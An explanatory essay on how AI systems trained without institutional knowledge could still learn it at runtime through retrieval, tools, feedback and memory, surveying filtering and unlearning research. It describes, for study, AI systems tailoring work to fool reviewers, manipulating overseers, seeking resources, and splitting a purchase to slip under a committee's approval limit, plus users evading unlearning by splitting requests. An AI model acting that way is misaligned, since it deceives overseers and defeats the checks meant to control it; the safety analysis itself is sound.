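# How AI systems acquire knowledge of institutions at runtime through tools, retrieval and feedback

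## What it means to withhold institutional knowledge from an AI system

Institutional knowledge is knowledge of how economies, firms, governments, laws and infrastructure operators work. Language models, which learn by predicting text, pick up a great deal of it in training because so much of what people write concerns jobs, money, rules and officials. Under some proposals for safer AI, developers would withhold this knowledge by building domain-restricted systems, which are meant to know and work on only a limited subject such as materials science. They would leave out the text from which a model learns what a company is or how a ministry spends its money. Leaving a body of knowledge out of the training data, or removing it before release, is training-time exclusion. The system can still learn about institutions at runtime, the period in which people use it, because the instructions, documents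 and results it takes in can contain information about them.

*Pile of Law* (2022), a dataset for training legal language models, gives a sense of how much institutional text exists. It contains about 256 gigabytes from 35 sources, including statutes, regulations, court filings, contracts and government agency publications. A filter could identify most of this text by its source, but a novel about a bankruptcy or a forum thread on planning permission would be harder to identify.

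Institutional knowledge includes general concepts, such as that of a permit, which an authority grants and can refuse or withdraw, and specific facts, such as which office issues the permit to draw water from a particular river. A system cannot work out the specific facts by reasoning alone. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, an early proposal to separate a system's ability to learn from what it has learned, observed that a learner cannot guess a vocabulary, because logic and physics do not favour a Chinese dictionary over an English one. The same is true of a water authority's name. General concepts are harder to withhold, because a capable system might infer from scattered hints that somebody rations money and somebody can refuse a request. Drexler thought it could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer in this way from informal knowledge of the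 world.

Even a specific fact is hard to delete from training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by continuing a model's training in a second language, with chosen facts cut from the text in that language. When the researchers cut every sentence that mentioned both the subject of a fact and its answer, the model still scored 25.8 overall. When they cut all text on the subject, the score fell to 20.6, and a control with random cuts indicated that the volume of missing text did not explain the drop. The researchers suspect that the model pieces facts together across sentences. The model kept its English knowledge throughout, so neither score shows how a model would do if it had never learned the facts. By that standard, hiding who runs one pumping station means deleting everything about the station. A concept such as a permit is harder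 to remove because it has no single subject to delete.

General and specific knowledge also depend on each other. The name of the issuing office means little to a reader who does not know what a permit is. The ability to recognise, understand and apply new information, called absorptive capacity, depends on what the learner already knows.

### Why a developer would leave it out

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the main safety argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which is about people rather than institutions. They used "human model" to mean any learned representation of what people want, approve of, think or do, and asked safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without one.

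Their leading reason concerns audits. Suppose a very capable system designs a mass transit network. Engineers run it on data from an invented city, and the designs look sensible. How far that should reassure them depends, Kumar and Garrabrant argue, on what the system knows about its reviewers. If it knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has a model of human approval, the design may partly fit the reviewers instead of the city. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the point exact:

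odds that a passing design is good = prior odds × (chance that a good design passes ÷ chance that a bad design passes)

An AI system's knowledge of its reviewers raises the chance that a bad design passes review. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good and every good one passes. A passing design is then good 91% of the time if one bad design in ten also passes, but only 56% of the time if eight in ten do. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some pressure toward undetected flaws remains without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing a system will tend to end up with one whose flaws they cannot see. They expect this pressure to be weaker, since it acts only when people step in.

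They also worry that a bug may be more dangerous in a system that holds detailed knowledge of people than the same bug in a puzzle solver. They think a system that predicts people well would need only a small design change to manipulate them. A good psychological model makes it easier to find a loophole, hide an activity or guess how an overseer will react.

The argument extends fairly easily to institutions. A procurement committee reviews bids under published rules, and a system that knows how the committee scores them can tailor a bid to score well. Organisations also provide ways to get things done through people who have never met the system, such as purchase orders and legal notices, and using these takes no special insight into character. A system that doesn't know what they are should find it harder to act through them. But the argument doesn't fit institutions perfectly. Knowing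 a water board's budget rules is little help in deceiving its chair, and a system that knew no law could still learn flattery from its users.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a training plan along these lines called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in those subjects and uses transparency tools, which examine a model's internal computations, to check that it considers nothing else. Hubinger thought that such a model would be much less able to trick people, and that work such as protein folding might bring enough benefit to justify building such a narrow system. But he also thought that the system, pushed to the limit, would probably still acquire goals at odds with people's, and that even a model that considers only its own subject could build another with a wider scope. He added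 that a system that knows nothing about people cannot help with research on making AI serve them, so it might advance technology without advancing safety. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) makes a related proposal to withhold documents about how models work inside and about the methods for catching misbehaving ones.

Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated the question in February 2021. By then, oversight had become Garrabrant's main reason for keeping models from reasoning about people. Garrabrant thought that with enough work, overseers might learn to distinguish a model reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a model reasoning honestly about people from one planning to manipulate them. Garrabrant therefore concluded that the only worthwhile restriction was to keep models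 from reasoning about people at all.

Shah's main counterargument was that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight. If people grade only results, such as the flow rate of a simulated pump, the grades can carry little information about the graders. If they also grade the reasoning, which Shah and Garrabrant both thought important for safety, the system learns what its graders look for. Garrabrant raised this effect, and Shah, who had been more optimistic at first, accepted it. Shah guessed, with made-up figures, that grading the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold but add perhaps 1% in a marketing system, which already contains a lot of it. So a developer has to choose between a system that has learned about its overseers and one whose reasoning nobody has corrected. Garrabrant wanted more work on avoiding human models because so few people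 were doing any. Shah would not have put resources into it, because he was more hopeful about oversight and thought useful systems need a lot of information about what people want.

Shah also objected that a capable enough system could learn at runtime what its training left out. A science-only system somewhat more capable than people might be safe, because it would need to understand them to turn against them successfully. But a vastly more capable system with its own goals would have reason to seek resources, and therefore to study the outside world, and it could learn about people quickly. Excluding knowledge of people from training would then protect them only until the system acquired it.

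### Where knowledge sits and how it enters

A model stores what it learns during training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most deployed systems, the weights stay fixed between releases. Withholding institutional knowledge during training affects only the weights.

A model can also draw on knowledge in its context, the text it works from at one time, which includes instructions, documents and the conversation so far. It can use a fact or follow a pattern in that text without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. When the software clears the context, the model loses the fact. Examiners can test knowledge in the weights and use of the context separately. In a closed-book test, the model answers questions with no supporting text, while in an open-book test it answers the same questions with a passage that contains the answer. A model could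 fail every closed-book question on water law and still pass the open-book version.

Most runtime channels add text to the model's context. In retrieval, software searches a document store or the web for relevant passages and places them there. A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request, which the surrounding software runs before adding the output to the context. Task feedback is the response to an action, such as a score, an error, an approval or a refusal. Persistent memory is a set of records that the system keeps between sessions, so a fact can be outside both the weights and the context for months until the software loads it again. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, and it can restore knowledge that was originally excluded.

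Drexler had already proposed separate controls on the content a system starts with, the information it receives while learning, and what it retains. To limit what it retains, operators would restart the system from the same saved state before each task, so that it carried over nothing it had learned from earlier tasks.

### The pump-design assistant

A developer might train a pump-design assistant on physics and engineering, with no text on firms, law, markets or government. Engineers at a water utility might then use it to specify replacements for the machines in a pumping station. At release, the assistant cannot identify who operates the station or who approves its budget, and it may have no concept of an operator or a budget. It could learn these things later by ordinary means.

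| Channel | What might reveal the operator or the budget holder | How long the knowledge lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied documents | A maintenance report carries the operator's letterhead | Until the software clears the context |
| Web search and other tools | A search for a pump's failure history returns a news story on the council vote that paid for its replacement | Until the software clears the context |
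| Task descriptions and user instructions | An engineer asks for a design cheap enough for the regional board to approve without a hearing | Until the software clears the context |
| Task feedback | A purchasing system rejects a design and refers it to the finance committee | Until the software clears the context, unless the system saves it |
| Persistent memory | A note from March records that the committee refused two designs above a certain price | Until somebody deletes the record |
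| Fine-tuning | The developer retrains the assistant on a year of accepted designs and the letters that came with them | Until the developer replaces or retrains the model |

Some information about institutions reaches the system before any of these channels opens. Engineering texts cite standards bodies, and textbook exercises ask for the cheapest pipe. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them, and the task of designing a pump for a real town likely carries more.

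Restrictions on the interface can close or narrow the channels. An allowlist names the only sources or tools that a system may use and blocks the rest. Information-flow control labels data by origin or sensitivity and enforces rules on where data with each label may go. Such a rule could keep purchasing records from reaching the design model, for example. Declassification is a deliberate, limited exception to such a rule. The design model might receive the information that a proposal failed on price, but not the name of the committee that refused it.

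Drexler sketched an engineering assistant on similar lines. One module talks with users in words and sketches, another turns the conversation into a formal, essentially physical specification, and the modules that generate and test designs work from that specification. The first module could see a client's letterhead without passing it on to the others. Somebody must still decide what counts as physical, and a cost ceiling or a delivery date is a borderline case.

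### What experiments on institutional text exist

No published experiment appears to have removed institutional text from a model's training data and then measured what the model knew about institutions. Developers do not appear to do such filtering routinely either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of a recent model, describes safety filters that target duplicates, personal data and sexual content.

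In the closest filtering experiment, which had another purpose, Shayne Longpre and colleagues sorted the Pile, a large public training set, into nine kinds of source. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), they trained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), each without one kind. Removing the legal sources, 9% of the data, changed the average score on 27 question-answering tests by only 0.6 points. None of the reported groups of tests covered law, so the result doesn't directly measure what the model knew about it. A more informative finding is that removing general web pages lowered scores on academic questions far more than removing the academic sources did. The researchers suggest that web text and books cover most topics anyway. If the same is true of law, a developer who deletes the statutes still leaves much of the subject in the training data.

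In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024), Neil Majithia and Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute studied how much language models depend on government websites. They used unlearning, which changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge. They raised the prediction error of five small models on 20 government web pages about welfare benefits, while holding it roughly steady on an encyclopedia article on English constitutional law, to try to remove specific facts but keep general knowledge of government. Each model answered 18 questions before and after unlearning, and one person graded the answers by hand. Errors of knowledge rose by 42.6% on average, though answers to some questions did not change at all. The damage was greatest where few other websites could answer the question, such as how two benefits interact, and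 least on widely discussed topics such as mental health support. The experiment is small, but its results fit the suspicion that secondary sources preserve institutional knowledge after the official text has gone.

Other researchers have tried to make models unlearn economics and law as exam subjects, and scores in related subjects fell too. In an appendix to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project on removing hazardous knowledge, unlearning school economics lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score in that subject from 60.2% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score in econometrics, which the researchers meant to preserve, fell from 45.6% to 36.8%. Unlearning law had a similar effect, whereas unlearning physics left scores in related mathematics almost unchanged. The method in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) also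 removed more than intended.

A more recent method, in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), works on the model's answers. Its basic version cut accuracy in law from 39.9% to 21.6% and barely changed accuracy in jurisprudence, but the share of valid answers to the law questions also fell from 94% to 52%, so part of the apparent forgetting was a failure to give valid answers. These results do not establish that institutional knowledge is unusually hard to separate from other knowledge, since econometrics may simply be closer to economics than mathematics is to physics. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) does not settle the question, because it measured only general abilities after a slice of economics text was unlearned.

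Most evidence on withheld knowledge therefore comes from other subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) filtered out biology with possible uses in weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed discussion of AI itself, discarding 9.3% of the main training data. Vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, lack knowledge of everything that came later.

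Some of these results apply to institutions better than others. Weapons biology has its own vocabulary and a fairly small literature, while employers, prices and officials appear in almost every kind of writing, so success in filtering out weapons biology probably overstates how well a filter could remove knowledge of institutions. Findings on how a model uses a document placed in its context should carry over better, because the mechanism is the same whatever the document is about, provided the model has the concepts to understand it.

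## How models use withheld knowledge when a document supplies it

A water utility that buys the pump-design assistant will probably connect it to the utility's own files, such as maintenance reports, pump specifications and meeting minutes. The assistant can then retrieve a fact that the developer kept out of the weights and use it in an answer, without being retrained.

### From a document to an answer

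For *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a fairly typical retrieval pipeline to test language models on the customs law of Bangladesh. Their software first split the documents into passages. It kept 4,858 clauses and similar units whole and cut the 82 clauses that were too long into overlapping pieces of 1,200 characters.

An embedding model then converted each passage into a list of numbers, 3,072 of them in this case. Embedding models give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. A database stores the lists as an index. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the software compares the question's list q with each passage's list d:

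similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for how large their numbers are. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Sobhani and colleagues kept the 40 closest matches, replaced each piece with the full clause it came from, dropped duplicates and passed on at most ten clauses.

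Matching a question to a passage does not require the answer. The question "Who approves new pumps at Mill Lane?" will score well against minutes that discuss approving new pumps at Mill Lane, whoever approves them. BM25, an older method, doesn't need the answer either, because it scores passages on the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

The software then places the passages in the context with the question, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses its fixed weights to compute

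P(next token | passages, question, answer so far)

The model relies on its weights for grammar, some knowledge of words like "approve" and the ability to pick out the relevant sentence, but it takes the name from the passage. If somebody edits the minutes so that a harbour trust, rather than the regional board, approves the pumps, the model's answer should change even though its weights have not.

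Developers could easily overlook the embedding model, which is usually a separate language model with its own training data. Filtering the training data of the model that writes the answers therefore leaves the embedding model's knowledge of institutions in place. The embedding model could then match a question about who approves spending to a paragraph on delegated authority, even if the answering model would never have made the connection.

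Answering questions from retrieved documents depends little on the facts a model has stored. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on the original text and one on a version that replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other named things with placeholders such as PERSON184. The anonymised models lost almost all ability to answer factual questions from memory. But when the software retrieved Wikipedia passages, an anonymised model of 1.7 billion parameters scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, while its ordinary counterpart scored 35.7%. On a trivia test, it scored 63.4% against 52.8%. Retrievers built from anonymised models also found the right passages more often than those built from ordinary models.

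The models were small, and Cohen and colleagues trained them further on each test before scoring them. The software also replaced names in the questions and passages with placeholders and restored the real names afterwards, so the anonymised models never had to handle an unfamiliar name. Even so, this experiment is closer to the institutional case than most. The training text included news about politics and business, and anonymising it removed most of the names of boards and ministries but kept the sentences about what they do. This is roughly equivalent to withholding specific institutional facts and leaving the general concepts. The models used documents better as a result, which suggests that removing stored facts could make a system rely more heavily on whatever it reads.

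### A filtered model with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a document can make up for filtered training data. Their *Deep Ignorance* project removed weapons-related biology from the data. To build the filter, they asked a language model to extract terms from papers on the subject, specifically scientific keywords that seldom appear in general text, which produced a list of about 6,000. The strong filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored nearly half of them.

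They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and kept everything else the same. On multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, the strong filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. The average on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

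A similar word list for institutions would include "permit", "budget" and "contract", and discarding every document that contains two of them would probably remove a large part of the web. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. If they are right, filtering could remove the name of a pumping station's operator but not the idea that somebody can refuse a request.

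To test the models with supplied documents, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers on the filtered subject. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book version, which included the abstract in the context. The researchers suggest that the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the context, which would explain the remaining gap.

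The open-book condition works like retrieval that never fails, since the right passage is always present and nothing in it misleads. Retrieval from a real document store would be less reliable. The questions were also designed to be easy for anyone with the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in an unfamiliar field but is weaker evidence of what else it can do there.

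O'Brien and colleagues argue that search tools add little risk in dangerous biology, because a person who can get a model to look something up could usually have looked it up directly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a domain-restricted system's knowledge of institutions, where the worry is what the system itself might do with the knowledge rather than what a user might learn. The utility's engineers already know who approves their budget, but that doesn't make it safer for the assistant to find out.

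O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same result could be useful to a company running a filtered model on its own servers, which could attach a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users and withhold it from everyone else. A utility could similarly restrict access by task, giving the assistant the maintenance records but not the meeting minutes. It would still have to remove any letterheads and references to committees from the records.

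### Suppressing the subject instead of removing it

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts how a model processes a subject. The training preserves the model's internal activity on ordinary text, but on text about the unwanted subject it pushes that activity into directions at right angles to the original ones, so that later stages of the computation can no longer use it. This affects a passage in the context as well as a stored memory, because both pass through the same layers. Filtered models with circuit breaking had trouble answering the open-book questions correctly even when given the abstract. No defence the researchers tested withstood further training on the subject combined with supplied documents.

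Circuit breaking had a drawback even for biology. Adding it to the strongly filtered model lowered the general average from 55.5% to 52.6%, according to figures published with *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline model from EleutherAI, which led the project. A variant that also trained the model against simulated attacks on its internal activity scored 56.6%.

Circuit breaking would probably do more collateral damage if it targeted knowledge of institutions rather than pathogens. A pump designer can go years without reading about pathogens, but a maintenance report may mention a contractor, an invoice and a spending limit on the same page as the vibration readings. If the model's processing broke down wherever such words appeared, it might also be unable to use the readings. When researchers tried to make models forget law or economics as exam subjects, the models also got worse at neighbouring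 subjects. Nobody appears to have tested circuit breaking on institutional text, so it is unclear how finely it could separate an invoice from a vibration reading.

### Why removal cannot govern supplied text

A year before the first *Deep Ignorance* results, a group at Google DeepMind had argued that removing knowledge from a model could never be enough. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, were writing about unlearning as a way to stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks. They used "ununlearning" for the return of removed knowledge, or the arrival of knowledge the model never had, through the context. Let M be the original model, M′ the same model after unlearning, and X the forbidden material. They argue that a user can find a prompt for which

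M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

In other words, with the right text in front of it, the altered model behaves much as the original did.

Their main example is a hypothetical model that has learned six simple features of animals: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer then removes the concept "tiger" perfectly. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because it uses them to recognise other animals, so a user can restore "tiger" by telling the model that a tiger is a big striped cat. Deleting "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer recognise zebras.

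The concept of a permit could return to the pump-design assistant in the same way. A user manual could explain that a permit is a limit on how much water a station may draw, set by a group of people who can later reduce it. An engineering model has to understand people, limits, and how limits change over time, so the developer could make that explanation useless only by removing ideas the assistant needs for designing pumps.

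Shumailov and colleagues emphasise that even exact unlearning, which leaves a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, does not solve the problem. Their argument therefore applies equally to data excluded from training and data removed later. They conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to be limited because the meaning of a request depends on its context.

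A developer could also teach the model that some knowledge is off limits. The developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, though, and a user could get around the restriction by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Users can also learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing. Institutional knowledge adds another difficulty. To teach a model to stop reasoning whenever a budget committee comes up, the developer would have to teach it to recognise budget committees, which is part of the knowledge being withheld.

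*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people often call unlearning: removing information from a model and suppressing information in its outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a model whose training data was filtered can still repeat the withheld information after reading it in an abstract, and a model behind an output filter may know a subject thoroughly but never mention it.

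Neither goal quite matches the purpose of a domain-restricted system. In Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument, the danger is that a system fits its design to the reviewers. It could do this without naming a reviewer or mentioning a committee, so a filter that searched the design for such words would find nothing. Removing the knowledge from the weights addresses the right problem, but only until the reviewers' scoring rules appear in the context. The audit is informative only if the knowledge does not influence the design, however the system acquired it.

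### Looking up a rule and planning around it

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, but the open-book results support its argument in the simplest case, where the model has to find an answer that is in the passage. Planning is harder. Suppose the minutes record that a finance committee refused two pump designs costing more than £40,000 and approved one that cost less. The assistant can copy the committee's name when asked who approves designs, but it has to compare three decisions when asked what price is likely to succeed. If it proposed buying the pump as two separate orders of £25,000, it would be relying on information that is not in the minutes, namely that a buyer can split an order and that the committee may look at each part separately.

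A copied answer is therefore weaker evidence than a plan, because it shows only that the fact reached the model. A plan would show that the model could connect the fact to how the rest of the institution works. A filtered model might be able to copy the fact but not make that connection. Neither the biology questions nor the tests of anonymised models distinguish between these two abilities.

The customs-law benchmark by Sobhani and colleagues tests institutional knowledge and partly addresses the harder case. They collected 644 official documents issued between 1969 and 2025, in which later rules amend earlier ones, and wrote 3,050 questions of eight types. Nine recent models answered from memory, from passages found by the retrieval pipeline, and from the full text of the right documents. All nine did worst from memory, better with retrieval, and best with the right documents. The scores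 below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the highest average when given the right documents.

| Type of question | From memory | Retrieved passages | Right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What value does one named rule set? | 41.8% | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| What value applied on a given date? | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| What value applied some time before or after a given date? | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
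| In what order did these undated changes happen? | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Why did the policy change? | 28.0% | 48.6% | 61.0% |
| What is the correct value, despite a misleading statement? | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| Average of all eight types | 35.4% | 57.1% | 68.5% |

On questions that required looking up a single rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 30.1% from memory and 94.1% with retrieved passages. Retrieval worked slightly better than providing the full documents, possibly because the model had less irrelevant text to read. This is the benchmark's most worrying result for a developer who wants to hide the duty on a product or the name of an approving office, because one well-chosen clause is enough to supply the answer.

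Questions about a sequence of rules were harder. No single clause gives the order of several amendments, and a search by meaning often misses some of them, so retrieval added less than six points to GPT-5.2's score on that task. Giving the model the right documents added about forty points, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the passages. Sobhani and colleagues expect a search method that takes dates into account to narrow the gap. A system with a basic search tool may therefore recover less of an institution's history than of its current rules, but a better tool would weaken that protection.

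The benchmark's results apply only partly to domain-restricted systems. Nobody had removed customs law from the nine models. They already had concepts such as tariff and amendment, and some of the documents may have been in their training data. The scores therefore indicate how much a document helps a model that has the concepts but lacks many of the specifics. The questions also don't test planning, since none involves getting a shipment through customs more cheaply. Stronger models are already in use, though, so the scores probably understate what a current system could do with the same documents.

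For the last type of question in the table, Sobhani and colleagues put a confident statement of the wrong rule into the prompt. No model gave the right answer more than 27.6% of the time, even with the correct documents supplied. Similarly, an engineer's outdated remark about who approves spending could override the current minutes. It isn't clear whether a system with no trained knowledge of institutions would be more easily misled. It would have less to check the remark against, but in tests by Cohen and colleagues, the anonymised models performed better than ordinary ones when the right passage was missing, and declined to answer more often.

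## Whether a model can understand institutions it has no concepts for

All nine models in the customs-law test already had the concept of a tariff. A domain-restricted system might lack such concepts, and a procurement rule could then be of little use to it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal studied the same difficulty in companies. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows.

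Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's research spending produces inventions and also helps the firm understand other people's. For example, a company with its own chemists can read a rival's patent, see why it matters and use part of it, while a company that has never employed a chemist may get nothing from the same patent. A firm that already knows a little about a field also learns the next thing faster, and one that stays out for too long may not notice what it is missing.

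A model faces similar hurdles, although it has no departments or commercial ends. The pump-design assistant would have to recognise that a document matters. In a folder of vibration readings, a memo headed "Revised delegation limits" looks irrelevant unless the reader knows that managers can approve spending only up to a set amount. The assistant would also have to understand the memo's terms and then apply them, for instance by proposing a pump that the station manager can approve alone.

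Cohen and Levinthal also described gatekeepers, employees who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. An embedding model does part of this job when it selects the memo. But a gatekeeper helps little if colleagues lack the background to follow the translation. Likewise, the assistant still has to make sense of the memo.

### What a model from 1930 made of Python

Vintage models are the closest natural experiment, because they lack some concepts that every modern model has, although they do have the concept of an institution. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would not work as well because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge.

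The best-known vintage model is talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest vintage model they knew of. Its gap in knowledge is almost the reverse of the pump-design assistant's. The training text includes newspapers and case law, so it covers courts and companies extensively, but it should contain nothing about digital computers, although a few later facts did slip in.

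Levine and colleagues tested whether such a model could learn to program from examples. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples and used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, as the test. Each model had 100 attempts at a problem and passed if any attempt worked. They compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained on old text and the other on the modern web.

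The vintage models did far worse. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This may show an understanding of inverse functions, as Levine and colleagues suggest, but a model with 100 attempts could also swap the sign by luck. Scores rose slowly but steadily with model size.

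The writer Robin Sloan concluded that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, but that talkie "can't, not really". Sloan added that the launch tests are only a start.

Several things make the result hard to apply to institutions. The modern twins had seen Python in training, so the gap between each pair reflects both stored knowledge and the ability to learn from examples. A modern model trained on the web with all code removed would have made a better comparison. The old text was also noisy. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventionally scanned text as from human transcriptions of the same pages, or 70% after simple cleaning. But talkie came close to its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, so an inability to read probably doesn't explain its trouble with code.

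The coding test probably overstates how hard it would be for a model to pick up institutional concepts from documents, for two reasons. One wrong character can break a Python program, whereas a reader with only a rough idea of what a tender is can still act on a rule about tenders. And little that people wrote before 1931 resembles a computer program, while much engineering text resembles a procurement rule.

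Later vintage models have not settled the question. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but no release appears to have followed, and in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduced a vintage model for Classical Chinese. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of older text. The experiment that would matter most here is to describe "future" events in the context and see how the model reacts, but they left that for future work.

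No published study appears to have tested whether a vintage model can apply a modern statute or contract it is given. The results of such a test might be hard to interpret, because the model could fail from poor instruction-following rather than a missing concept. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, the instruction-tuned version of talkie struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, on which recent reasoning models scored above 90%.

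Luo and colleagues found that unfamiliar prose can lower a model's accuracy even when the subject is familiar. They took a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, kept only the scenes about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in an older style. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of their own 1913 model rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. An assistant trained on engineering reports might likewise lose a modest amount of accuracy on legal drafting simply because of how lawyers write.

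### New words for familiar things

Learning a new word is easier than learning a new concept, but it is still fairly hard for models. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and phrases, dated each one, and tested 21 language models on words from before and after the end of their training data. Another model graded the definitions the models gave against a reference.

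The 13 proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of the older words but only 11.1% of the newer ones. When given one sentence that used the word, they correctly defined 31.2% of the newer words, including some they could have defined without it. Among newer words that a model had failed to define from the word alone, the models correctly defined 25.8% after seeing one sentence.

The models did much better when they only had to choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence. They chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they could not define. Kim and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence of understanding, since a model can place a word without being able to explain it. An assistant might similarly use "tender" correctly in a sentence while understanding little of what a tender involves.

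Kim and colleagues also gave three of the models web search. The scores below cover words that first appeared after each model's training data ended, 46 to 55 words per model.

| Model | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

These figures count only fully correct definitions. With search, GPT-5.6 Sol gave partly correct definitions for another 23% of the words, so it missed the meaning entirely for only about one word in fourteen. A single sentence often doesn't explain a term, but a system that can search for more text will usually work out the meaning. But all the models started with knowledge of how modern Korea works, and most of the new words probably named things they could understand immediately. The task should be harder for a system without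 the underlying concepts.

Institutional words were the easiest to define unaided. The proprietary models defined 37% of them from the word alone, compared with 27% of colloquial words. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the words' structure. Two-thirds of the institutional words are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning, as in the English phrase "water abstraction licence". This advantage would shrink for a domain-restricted system, because guessing the meaning of the whole phrase depends on knowing words like "licence", which a developer who filters out institutional text is also trying to remove.

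A familiar word can also mislead. Kim and colleagues describe a new acronym that was misread because it matched an established word. They also asked models how a word had been formed, with and without its definition. The definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for new words but by only 3.3 for older ones, which suggests that a model may accept a definition more readily for a term it has never seen than for one it already knows in another sense.

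### Explanations and examples

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

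In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a whole Kalamang grammar at once, translated into the language about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones should do at least as well.

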